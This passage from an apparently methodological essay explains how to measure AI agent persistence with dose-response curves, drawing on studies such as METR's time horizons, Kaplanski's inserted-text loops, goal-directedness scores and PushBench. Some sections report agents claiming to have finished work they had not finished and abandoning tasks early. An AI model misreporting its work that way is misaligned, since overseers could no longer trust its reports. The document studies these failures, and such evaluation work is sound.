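An experimenter can find a half-effect dose for these data without fitting a curve. Success falls by 29 points between 6 and 12 extra calls, or about 4.8 points per call, so a straight line between those two points crosses 50% near 11 extra calls. Success reaches 45%, half of the 90% baseline, at 12 extra calls. The midpoint between ceiling and floor is at 12.0 or 8.4 extra calls, depending on which fitted curve is used.

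The usual terms, "relative" and "absolute", don't make clear which of these a paper means, because "absolute" is defined in different ways. Ritz and colleagues call the dose at the midpoint between the limits a relative effective dose and the dose at a fixed response, such as 50% of all runs, an absolute one. They consider the absolute dose usually more relevant for yes-or-no outcomes. But *A design approach for bitopic kinase inhibitors*, a pharmacology paper, uses "absolute" for half of the response in the untreated control, which would be 45% here. It is safer to write the reference out in full, as in "success fell to half its unblocked rate at 12 extra calls".

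The best reference for comparing agents is usually the obstacle size at which success falls to half its unblocked rate. A fixed threshold of 50% works poorly because an agent that succeeds in 52% of unblocked runs will cross it at almost any obstacle, and one that starts at 40% is already below it. The midpoint between the curve's upper and lower limits can make a small drop look like a large one. If success falls from 90% to 80% and then stays there, the curve has a midpoint at 85%, although no obstacle comes close to halving the agent's success rate.

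### Sample size and the midpoint

The standard error of a success rate, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

for *n* independent runs with success rate *p*. At 45% success it is about 5 points with 100 runs and 10 points with 25. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

An error at the largest obstacle also moves the midpoint. If 40 of 100 runs had succeeded at the 12-call detour instead of 45, the line would cross 50% at 10.2 extra calls, and if 50 had succeeded, at 12.0. With 25 runs, an equally likely error could produce a success rate of 35%, which would put the crossing at 9.7 calls, or 55%, which would leave success above 50% at every size tested. Allowing for error at the 6-call detour too, the 95% interval for the crossing is roughly 9 to 13 calls with 100 runs at each size. An experiment like this one therefore can't distinguish between two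 agents with half-effect doses of 11 and 12 calls.

The simplest 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus about two standard errors, but it is often too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of language models with known success rates. With 100 questions, the simple interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. It is least reliable when the true rate is near 0% or 100%, as it tends to be for the largest and smallest obstacles. If all 25 runs succeed, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. The Wilson interval, one of the paper's recommended alternatives, runs from 87% to 100% in that case.

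These formulas also assume that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task usually aren't. Suppose the 100 runs are ten runs of each of ten tasks, and the agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest. The experimenter then effectively has only ten observations, and the standard error for a wider population of tasks is about 16 points instead of 5. This is an extreme case, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that on real tests, accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to add tasks than to repeat the same ones.

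### Choosing a model, or none

*Simple, robust and near optimal designs* describes the usual experiment as a control and several increasing doses, each repeated. In a persistence test, obstacle sizes take the place of doses. A four-parameter curve fitted to only four sizes has as many parameters as data points, so a close fit is no evidence that the shape is right. Six or more sizes would be better, including at least one where success has clearly levelled off.

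The experimenter can also fix a parameter in advance. If no run can pass without completing the detour, it is reasonable to fix the floor at 0 and estimate the other three parameters. Fixing the ceiling at 100% as well would be wrong for the report task, because 10 of the unblocked runs failed.

When the agent attempts many tasks several times each at several obstacle sizes, a mixed-effects model is a better choice. It gives each task its own midpoint and estimates how widely the midpoints are spread. It can also make the estimates more precise. In simulations with continuous responses, *Marginalization in nonlinear mixed-effects models with an application to dose-response analysis* (2017) found that models describing only the average had standard errors 1.5 to 2 times as large as those of a mixed-effects model for the dose that produces 90% of the full effect.

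It is often best not to fit a curve. A table of success rates with intervals is enough if there are only three or four sizes, and it is the only accurate way to report success that falls and then rises again. For the report task, the four counts and the interpolated crossing are enough.

### Kaplanski's text loops

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) reports the most thorough dose-response experiment on language models. It measures how much inserted text changes the course of a model's writing, and whether the change lasts. In each run, the model, mainly OpenAI's small gpt-4o-mini, continued a text for 30 steps, and a program added each output to the end of the text before the next step. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted a passage of a set length. Pilot runs used passages as short as 5 tokens. The main experiment used eight lengths from 20 to 400 tokens, with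 200 runs at each length and 200 more with no insertion.

These loops have no task, so nothing counts as success. Software converted the recent text at each step into a list of numbers, giving similar texts similar numbers, and sorted these lists into 12 groups. Raw switching is the share of runs that ended in a different group from their unperturbed partners. Net switching is raw switching minus the stochastic floor of 34.7%.

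| Tokens inserted | Raw switching | Net switching (points) | Moved to a new group at once and ended there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 | 7.0% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 | 3.5% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 | 9.0% |
| 160 | 60.5% | 25.8 | 11.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 | 13.0% |
| 300 | 65.5% | 30.8 | 14.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 | 16.0% |

Kaplanski puts the raw half-effect dose at about 40 tokens. A four-parameter curve gave 36, a mixed-effects model 41, and repeated resampling of the data a median of 52. The estimates differ partly because "half" can be defined in more than one way. The four-parameter curve runs from 28% to 69% and reaches its midpoint, 48.5%, at 36 tokens, but it reaches 50% at 41 tokens. Its lower limit is also below the measured floor of 34.7%, so its estimate for no insertion is too low.

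The resampling interval for the midpoint is wide, from 8.5 to 242 tokens, despite 1,800 runs. All the starting texts came from five families of prompts, such as philosophical or practical ones, and resampling five families can't give a precise midpoint. The interval around the floor, 31% to 39%, is probably too narrow, because Kaplanski computed it from 600 ordered pairs, but 50 sets of four control runs contain only 300 distinct pairs.

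The floor matters more than any of these details. Because 35% of pairs differ with no insertion, a switching rate of 50% is a net effect of only 15 points. If the floor had been 50%, the raw half-effect dose would have been zero. The net effect peaks at 32 points, so it never reaches the 50 points that Kaplanski requires for a net half-effect dose. That threshold is demanding, since the net effect can't exceed 65 points with this floor. The net effect reaches 16 points, half its observed peak, at 50 tokens.

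### Whether the change lasts

Kaplanski used two measures of lasting change. To count under either, a run must change group when the text is inserted. For the looser measure, retained source-basin escape, the run must also end outside its original group. For the stricter one, destination-coherent persistence, it must end in the group it first moved to. A run that moves from group A to B and ends in C meets only the looser measure.

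In the main experiment, the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, so the model could no longer see the inserted text after 10 to 15 steps. At 400 tokens, 69 of 200 runs changed group at the insertion. Of these, 32 ended in the new group, 13 returned to their original group and 24 ended in another group. The strict measure is therefore 16% and the loose one 28%. Kaplanski elsewhere gives the loose figure as about 36%, which exceeds the share of runs that changed group at all and may come from a separate grouping of the data. Both measures are well below half, even using the higher figure.

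When the loop kept its whole history, the change lasted much more often. Kaplanski also extended the doses to 3,000 tokens, with 100 runs at each dose above 400 tokens.

| Tokens inserted, full history | Changed group at insertion | Ended outside the original group | Ended in the first new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 600 | 85% | 69% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
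| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

The loose measure crosses 50% just below 400 tokens. The strict measure first reaches 50% at 1,500 tokens, with an interval from 41% to 61%, and Kaplanski sensibly places the crossing only within a region of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The true rate on the strict measure may never reach 50%, though, because if it were the same at all four doses from 1,000 tokens up, chance would produce a spread this wide about 6% of the time.

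The 32% result at 2,000 tokens is 14 points below the average of its two neighbours. Kaplanski found that this dip shrank to 6.5 points when the software recorded the "first new group" three steps later. Immediately after the insertion, the text being grouped is mostly the insertion itself.

Running the loops for another 50 steps, with the original groups, shrank the dip from 14 points to 4. Most of the change came from the 2,000-token runs, whose rate rose from 31% to 46%. The rate can rise because a run that has wandered off can return to its first new group. The interval for the remaining dip extends from a 16-point dip to a 7-point bump, so it includes both no dip and one of the original size. The longer runs make a real dip less likely but don't rule it out.

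### How the grouping changes the answer

The 12 groups serve as an outcome test, and changing them changes the results. In the limited-memory loop at 400 tokens, the strict measure is 16% with 12 groups, 10% with four, and 39.5% with a method that sets the number of groups automatically. With 12 groups, the measure rises from 16% to 27% if the software uses only the model's last output instead of the last 4,000 characters.

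The full-history results depend even more on how the data are grouped. When Kaplanski regrouped the data with the extra 50 steps included, the strict rate for 1,500 tokens at step 29 fell from 51% to 19%, although only the boundaries between groups had changed, not the runs or the step. Lasting change in the limited-memory loop stays below half under every grouping tried, but the half-effect dose of 1,500 tokens does not hold under all of them.

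### What carries over to goal tests

Kaplanski's design, with its repeated controls, many doses, fixed rule for comparing endings, and separate scores for immediate and lasting change, carries over well, but the numbers do not. Kaplanski repeated some of the broader patterns on gpt-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model, but not the half-effect doses or the 35% floor, and included no other company's models. An experimenter has to measure the floor again for each agent and task.

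A loop that returns to its old group hasn't recovered a goal, because it never had one. An agent that finds a new route to the same result might produce very different text and be counted as having switched groups, even though it has persisted in its goal. A persistence test for agents therefore has to score outcomes instead of groups.

Disagreement between pairs is also the wrong main score once runs can pass or fail. In the invented report task, independent blocked and unblocked runs would disagree 54% of the time at the largest block. Subtracting the 18% floor leaves 36 points, but success falls by 45 points. Some pairs disagree because the blocked run succeeded and the unblocked one failed, which partly hides the loss.

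Many harnesses trim or summarise long conversations. Because longer detours add more text, a fixed memory limit might remove the original instruction only at the largest obstacles. The curve would then show a sudden collapse caused by the harness rather than the agent. Recording what remained in the conversation at each obstacle size would show whether this happened.

### Reading too much into a curve

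A fitted curve can be wrong beyond the largest obstacle tested, even though it continues smoothly there. The two curves for the report task agree within about a point at every size tested but differ by 16 points at a detour of 24 calls, which is beyond the tested range. Kaplanski's strict measure rose from 18% to 51% between 200 and 1,500 tokens, increasing at every step in the table. Extending that trend would have predicted more than 51% at 2,000 tokens, but the measured rate was 32%.

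Numbered categories can also pass for doses. The drops given earlier for Hunyuan-3-High, from rewriting a tool's description and from removing a tool, belong to a set of 67 edits. Xu and colleagues sorted these into four levels, from small changes to whole-tool changes:

| Level | Edit | Tasks | Drop in success | Net tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrite a tool's description | 19 | 21.1 points | 4 |
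| 2 | Change a tool's list of allowed values | 6 | 16.7 points | 1 |
| 3 | Add a tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 points | 1 |
| 4 | Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 points | 1 |

These points don't establish that agents cope better with larger edits, although a curve through them would suggest it. The edits differ in kind, the groups contain different tasks, and the last three levels each lost a single task. Likewise, a half-effect dose of 0.15 on Gupta's scale for rewording tasks would not correspond to any particular edit.

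A smooth average curve can also come from tasks that each have a sharp limit. Suppose the 100 runs at each size in the report example are one run of each of 100 different tasks. The agent always fails 10 of them. Each of the others has a fixed breaking point, which is between 0 and 2 extra calls for 4 tasks, between 2 and 6 for 12, between 6 and 12 for 29, and beyond 12 for the remaining 45. The agent then succeeds on 90, 86, 74 and 45 tasks at 0, 2, 6 and 12 extra calls, the same totals as before. No single task shows a gradual decline, so the steepness of 2.2 reflects only how the breaking points vary between tasks.

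Repeating each task at the same obstacle size distinguishes the two cases. With five runs per task at the 12-call detour, a task with a fixed breaking point would either succeed every time or fail every time. If every run instead had the same 45% chance of success, only about 7% of tasks would have five matching results.

Kaplanski's pilot data may show this kind of mixture. As the insertion grew from 20 to 80, 200 and 400 tokens, the average switching rate went from 26% to 34%, 54% and 48%. For philosophical prompts it went from 10% to 40%, 90% and 50%, while for reflective prompts it rose only from 30% to 40%. Kaplanski interprets the five prompt families as having five different response shapes. Ten runs per figure are too few to support that interpretation, but the gap between 90% and 40% at 200 tokens is hard to attribute to chance alone.

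## Telling persistence from ability, task length and sensible giving up

In the invented report task, success falls from 90% with no block to 45% with the largest one. The agent may be less persistent when the obstacle is larger, but there are other possible explanations. A detour makes the task longer, and agents fail longer tasks more often. The agent may also lack a skill that the detour needs, or have a good reason to stop. Even a flat curve wouldn't establish that an agent is committed to a goal, because some systems recover from damage without having anything most people would call a goal.

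### How much of the fall length explains

Suppose every call carries the same risk of ruining the run. An agent that gets through 6 calls 90% of the time then has a risk of about 1.7% per call, and its success rate over *n* calls is

$$S(n) = 0.9^{\,n/6}$$

This predicts 87% for 8 calls, 81% for 12 and 73% for 18. The invented agent scored 86%, 74% and 45%. With the small block, its score was about what length alone predicts, and the 7-point gap with the medium block could easily be chance. With the large block, length accounts for 17 of the 45 points lost, leaving 28 unexplained. The 95% interval for that 28-point gap is roughly 11 to 45 points.

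The prediction depends on a constant risk, and researchers disagree about whether agents have one. Most of the evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks that take people from about a second to 30 hours, and ran each agent about eight times on each task. They then fitted this curve to each agent's success rate:

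$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, *β* is the steepness of the curve and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The curve is the log-logistic dose-response curve with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, so a time horizon is a half-effect dose with task length as the dose. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. The suite has since grown to about 230 tasks, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described it as nearly saturated.

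Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant risk explains the same data about as well with one parameter fewer:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The horizon *h* is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task of length *h* has a 25% chance of completing one of length 2*h*. The invented agent would have a half-life of about 39 calls. Ord suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, which would mean that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes.

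Under the model, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But across models, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons, a wider gap than a constant risk would produce.

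Ord changed position in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to the data:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

The parameter *λ* sets the timescale, and *k* describes how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is the risk that a run that has not failed yet will fail at the next moment. It is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. If the hazard does fall, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on very short ones.

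The choice of *k* greatly affects how much of the invented agent's decline can be due to length:

| Invented example: risk per call | 6 calls | 8 calls | 12 calls | 18 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls along the route (*k* = 0.6) | 90% | 88% | 85% | 82% |
| Stays constant (*k* = 1) | 90% | 87% | 81% | 73% |
| Rises along the route (*k* = 1.8) | 90% | 84% | 69% | 47% |
| Observed with blocks | 90% | 86% | 74% | 45% |

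A falling risk would leave 37 points unexplained at the large block. A rising one would leave almost nothing.

### Why the curve cannot settle the matter

Kwa and colleagues' curve compares different tasks, so it cannot show how the risk of failure changes within any one of them. Suppose half the tasks in a test have a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half have a 20% risk. The average success rate over 10 steps is 51%. If every task had the same constant risk, the success rate over 20 steps would be 51% squared, or 26%. In this example it is 41%, because most of the runs that get through the first 10 steps are on the easy tasks. The risk therefore appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

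Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that tasks with constant risks and tasks with rising risks could each have produced any log-logistic curve with a steepness of 1 or less. More data on single runs would not distinguish between the two.

Repeating each task does help. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is

$$S_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\, t)$$

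If the risk of failure at each step stays constant within a task, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two equal runs as in one run twice as long. In the example above, two 10-step runs both succeed 82% of the time on the easy task and 1% of the time on the hard one. The average is 41%, the same as for one 20-step run. If the risk falls during a task, the single run has to be more than twice as long to have the same chance of success as the two shorter runs. If the risk rises, it has to be less than twice as long.

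Zhao applied this to METR's public records of individual runs and found no model whose 95% interval pointed clearly to a falling risk. In the older release, the intervals for all five of the strongest models pointed to a rising risk, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times. In the newer release, three of the five models that allowed that comparison gave the same result. When Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people rather than estimated their times, the intervals pointed to a rising risk for none of ten strong models.

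These results require strong assumptions. Repeated runs must be independent, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. A long task must also behave like a short one that continues for longer, which is doubtful, since a two-day software project may involve harder problems than a two-hour one. Because of this, Zhao recommends running the same task at several lengths, with repeats.

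That is also the best advice for an obstacle experiment, which can use the success rates of length-matched controls at 8, 12 and 18 calls instead of a formula.

A mixture of tasks, each with a constant risk per call, cannot explain the invented data, because it can make the risk appear to fall but never to rise. Here the risk appears to rise, from 1.7% per call on the original route to 8% per call between the 12-call and 18-call routes. So either the risk really rises along the route or the largest block adds some difficulty besides length.

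### Measuring what the agent could have done

An agent might fail a detour because it handles the approval tool badly, however firmly it pursues the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove differences in ability from the score. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and abilities for a given goal:

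$$GD = \frac{E[R] - E[R_0]}{E[R_c] - E[R_0]}$$

*E* means an average over runs. *R* is the agent's actual result, *R*₀ is the result of choosing actions at random, and *R*c is the best result possible with the agent's measured abilities. A score of 1 means the agent used all the ability it had, even if it did the task badly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. For example, an agent scores 0.75 if it builds a 16.5 cm tower when random choices would give 15 cm and full use of its ability would give 17 cm.

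The hard part is estimating *R*c. In one task from Everitt and colleagues, an agent measures blocks with a noisy ruler, then has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The researchers first had each model estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of that size for every block and stacked the two with the tallest estimates. The average height of those towers is the estimate of *R*c.

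There were four main tasks, each with three to five blocks:

- **Information gathering** is the two-block tower.
- **Cognitive effort** gives the agent the heights and asks it to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute** adds building those towers. One action in five is replaced by a random one, and one status message in five contains an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
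- **The combined task** also hides the heights, so the agent has to measure them.

The tests covered eight models in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and most of the others fell short on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

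The plan-and-execute task, which is the most like an obstacle test, shows why the correction matters. No model did it perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because their limited ability at the separate steps accounted for nearly all their mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building towers when that was the whole task, but no better than the other models at the full task.

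The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which is some evidence that the score measures a stable property. The score still depends on the agent trying its hardest at the small tasks. An agent that was equally careless at the small tasks and the full task would appear to have low ability and to be using it fully. The agent must also see how the steps fit together, or its poor planning will be mistaken for lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues excluded runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. Such runs were rare for the larger models, but a persistence test would have to keep them.

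### Testing the agent on the detour alone

A similar correction for obstacles would test the agent on the detour alone. The experimenter saves the state of the report task just after the large block, then starts a fresh run from there with instructions to collect the six approvals and file the report. In the earlier invented figures, 94 of 100 runs reach the upload tool, so multiplying 0.94 by the success rate on the detour predicts how often the agent would succeed in blocked runs if it used its full ability.

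| Invented example: success on the detour alone | Predicted with the large block | Observed | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 45% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 47% | 45% | 0.96 |

Random tool calls would almost never file a signed report, so *R*₀ is about 0 and the last column matches Everitt and colleagues' formula. In the bottom row, the agent does almost as well as its skill at the detour allows, so its steep curve is not evidence of a weak goal. In the top row, something other than lack of skill at the detour stops the agent in about 30 runs.

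The agent's difficulty could be finding the detour, because the instructions in the fresh run revealed the route. The experimenter can check by adding fresh runs whose instructions include the goal and the block but not the route. If success falls from 80% to 50% without the route, finding it is the main difficulty. If success stays near 80%, the agent can find and complete the detour, and the difficulty comes from meeting the block halfway through a run.

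High ability can also make a weak goal hard to detect. An agent with a 0.1% chance of failing on each call would complete an 18-call route 98% of the time. Its curve would be nearly flat because the detours are so easy for it, so the test would not show how it responds to obstacles it finds difficult.

### When stopping is sensible

Psychologists use a progressive-ratio schedule to measure how much effort an animal will make for a reward. The schedule requires more work each time for the same reward until the animal stops. A rat might have to press a lever once for its first food pellet, twice for the next, then 4, 8, 16 and 32 times. If it completes the 32 presses but gives up before reaching 64, its breakpoint is 32. Everitt and colleagues note that researchers also use such tasks with people and treat how long they persist as a sign of motivation.

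A breakpoint shows that the animal was willing to do that much work for the reward under those conditions. It can also show a change in motivation, for example if the same rat works up to 128 presses for a better food. It does not measure the strength of a goal on its own, because stopping also depends on fatigue, what else the animal could be doing and whether it expects to succeed.

A simple model shows the problem for an AI agent. Let *V* be the largest number of calls the finished report is worth, *n* the number of calls left and *p* the agent's estimate of its chance of success. Going on is worthwhile if

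$$pV > n$$

The large block leaves 15 calls of work. If *V* is 20, an agent that expects to succeed 80% of the time should continue, since 0.8 × 20 is 16, which is more than 15. An agent that expects to succeed half the time should stop, since 0.5 × 20 is only 10. The two agents value the report equally but have different breakpoints. With the small block, which leaves 5 calls of work, both should continue.

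A test could therefore vary the stated importance of the report and the stated cost of a call. If the agent accepts longer detours for a more important report, its stopping point depends on the value of the outcome, which would not be true of a habit. Everitt and colleagues tried something similar with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the two-block tower. The model did better when the prompt urged it to make an effort and worse when the prompt told it that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not come near the best result its skills allowed.

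Everitt and colleagues' height-estimation task is a kind of progressive-ratio test, because each extra measurement improves the estimate less than the last. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm after one measurement, 0.4 cm after four and 0.2 cm after sixteen. Some of the weaker models got stuck in loops and kept measuring, so a score based on the number of measurements would have rated them as highly persistent. Everitt and colleagues therefore compared medians, which a few looping runs can't distort much. They also had agents build a tower that fell down partway and recorded whether they rebuilt it. The results broadly matched the goal-directedness ranking, except for the Gemini models.

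Agents and rats have different reasons to limit their effort. Developers may train models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which Everitt and colleagues compare to an animal's need to save energy. An agent that stops early may be following that training. Raising the effort required within a single run also lengthens the conversation, so the agent might stop because it has lost track of the task. Testing each level of effort in a fresh run avoids this problem.

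### Agents that stop before the count is complete

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep working until they reach a required number of items. Its benchmark, PushBench, includes 36 tasks in which an agent must find 10, 25, 50 or 100 different items in a code repository, such as files that match a description. The items are meant to be fairly easy, so a failure at 100 should reflect persistence more than skill. A program checks each submitted item and counts the valid ones.

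Cai and colleagues call it premature stopping if the agent asks the user for help or ends the run early without claiming to have finished. If it claims to have finished when it hasn't, they call it false completion. Here is how the 36 tasks ended for two models from OpenAI, using the same basic harness:

| Model and set-up | Reached the count | Stopped early | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
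| GPT-4.1-mini, standard | 3 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 6 | 21 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 with added memory | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 with progress tracking | 28 | 0 | 8 |

GPT-4.1-mini never stopped early, but most of its submissions were duplicates, and it reached the count half as often as GPT-5.4. It would still rank above GPT-5.4 if persistence were measured by how rarely an agent quits.

GPT-5.4 stopped early 21 times, largely because it lost track of its work rather than because it lacked persistence. When Cai and colleagues used a harness that blocked the agent from stopping before it reached the required count, its successes rose only from 6 to 8, so most of the runs it had stopped early would probably have failed within the step limit anyway. It did much better when the harness also recorded which pages it had searched and removed duplicate submissions. Adding memory alone, with no rule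 against stopping, more than halved the early stops.

The step limit is also tighter for larger targets. It allows 3 steps per item for a target of 10 items (30 steps) but only 1.8 per item for a target of 100 (180 steps). An agent can still reach the larger targets because it can submit several items in one step, but the limit may cause some of the decline.

Stronger commercial agents also did worse with larger targets. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 each reached a target of 50 in 7 of 9 tasks and a target of 100 in 3 of 9. If the risk per item were fixed, an agent would reach the target of 100 in about 5.4 of 9 tasks on average, but it would still manage 3 or fewer by chance about 9% of the time. Telling the agents to keep a checklist made no difference to their success.

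A separate set of PushBench tasks required small checks and repairs. GPT-5.4 completed no units of work across 96 runs that used either standard harnesses or harnesses that only blocked early stopping. With added memory, it reached the full count in over 40% of tasks. An agent that completes nothing has not had a chance to show whether it would persist, so those 96 runs are better evidence of how the model and harness work together than of the model's persistence.

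### Reading a decision to stop

Agents also often stop early in *BABA-Bench* (2026), which gives them long patient-advocacy cases. Of the 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent called a "finish" tool with required work still open, and only 21% reached the action limit. The main cause was that the agents had not worked out how to complete the case. Many also seem to have wrongly believed they were done, rather than given up on the goal, since 32% of the summaries that clearly claimed completion came from incomplete runs.

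Stopping can also reflect good judgement. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents try to get research software running, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose to stop in 25 runs and had succeeded in 20 of them. GPT-5.4-Mini chose to stop in 45 runs and had succeeded in 3. Evaluators would learn little about either agent by counting stops without checking the state of the work.

More capable agents may give up more often when they fail. Kwa and colleagues classified failed runs by GPT-4 and o1, both now old models. GPT-4 abandoned the task in 8 of its 31 failed runs and repeated failed actions in 12, while o1 abandoned the task in 16 of its 32 and repeated failed actions in 2. But o1 solved more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, where stopping may have been more reasonable. Its higher rate of abandonment therefore doesn't necessarily mean it was less persistent.

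In the invented example, the agent reported the block and stopped in 20 of the 100 runs with the large block, so giving up can account for at most 20 of the 55 failures. In another 25 failures, the agent delivered the right file in a way that the exact-state test rejects. The experimenter could resume the 20 stopped runs, tell the agent to continue and allow it the same number of calls as before. If 16 then succeeded, the agent had mostly stopped when it could have finished, whereas if only 2 succeeded, stopping was mostly a good decision. Telling the agent to continue hints that there is a way around the block, so a fairer version would also send that message in some runs where there is none.

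### Recovery without a goal

A flat curve is strong evidence of a goal only if systems without goals cannot produce one. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) tested how sorting algorithms, very simple programs that put a list of numbers in order, behave when damaged. Usually one central program moves the numbers, but here each number, or "cell", followed its own rule for when to move.

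In their version of bubble sort, a cell swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. In selection sort, each cell has a target position, at first the far left. It swaps with the cell there if that cell is larger, and otherwise moves its target one place to the right. The researchers then froze one, two or three cells. Other cells could still move a "movable" frozen cell, but not an "immovable" one. An error is a cell that is smaller than the one on its left when the sorting ends.

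| Average errors in 100 runs | 1 frozen cell | 2 frozen cells | 3 frozen cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, movable | 0 | 0.80 | 2.64 |
| Selection sort, movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble sort, immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection sort, immovable | 1.00 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

In this graded obstacle test, bubble sort made no errors with one movable frozen cell and, as is usual in such tests, did worse as the damage grew. Versions with a central program made more errors than those without one.

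Zhang and colleagues were most interested in whether the arrays would move away from their goal in order to reach it later, as James's frog does. They defined sortedness as the percentage of cells in the right order relative to the cell on their left, and delayed gratification as

$$D = \frac{\Delta S_{\text{up}} - \Delta S_{\text{down}}}{\Delta S_{\text{down}}}$$

Here Δ*S*down is the size of a temporary fall in sortedness and Δ*S*up is the size of the rise that follows. A fall of 10 points and a rise of 15 give a score of 0.5. One of the paper's figure captions instead describes the score as the ratio of rise to fall, which would be 1.5 in this example.

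Bubble sort's average score rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. Insertion sort's rose from 1.10 to 1.19, and selection sort's showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack more when there are obstacles, so the backtracking is not just random. They see this as a basic form of problem-solving that nobody wrote into the rules.

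There is a more ordinary explanation, and the paper supplies much of it. The rules are deterministic, and no cell ever checks whether its move worked or how well sorted the array is. Whether the array moves "away from the goal" also depends on how the experimenter measures distance. Here is bubble sort on four numbers, with nothing frozen:

| Invented example: array | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
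|---|---|---|
| 3 4 1 2 | 75% | 4 |
| 3 1 4 2 | 50% | 3 |
| 1 3 4 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 1 3 2 4 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

The first swap puts one more pair in the right order, as every swap in bubble sort does, even though it lowers sortedness by 25 points and so looks like a sacrifice for later gain. Measured by the number of correctly ordered pairs, the array never moves away from sorted order, with or without frozen cells. Frozen cells may simply change the order of the swaps in a way that makes sortedness dip more.

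The error counts may also have a mechanical explanation. If an immovable cell acts as a wall, bubble sort will order the numbers on each side but never move any across. This usually leaves one error on each side of the wall, close to the observed 1.91 per frozen cell. The array then behaves more like James's iron filings, pressed against the card, than like Romeo. Selection sort leaves one error per immovable cell, as a sorted array with one misplaced number would. Its cells can jump over the obstacle only because its rule includes long-distance swaps.

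Zhang and colleagues agree that everything the arrays do follows from their rules. They use "goal" in a minimal sense, to mean a state that a system can reach despite some range of difficulties, and the arrays have a goal in that sense. This usage is consistent, but it means that recovery alone can't show that an AI agent represents an outcome and chooses its actions to bring it about. Recovery can also come from a harness that retries failed calls or from the progress tracking in PushBench.

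A better test would be one where the usual response moves the agent further from the outcome. A bubble-sort cell makes the same swap regardless of the result, while an agent tracking an outcome should change its method. An experimenter could also have someone else file the signed report halfway through the run. An agent that checks for the outcome should notice and stop, while one following a procedure will probably keep collecting approvals.

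### What internal probes add

Another way to separate explanations is to look inside the model. Arghal and colleagues used a probe to decode GPT-OSS-20B's map of each maze. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map were accurate. We can't distinguish such mistaken beliefs from a weak goal using success rates alone.

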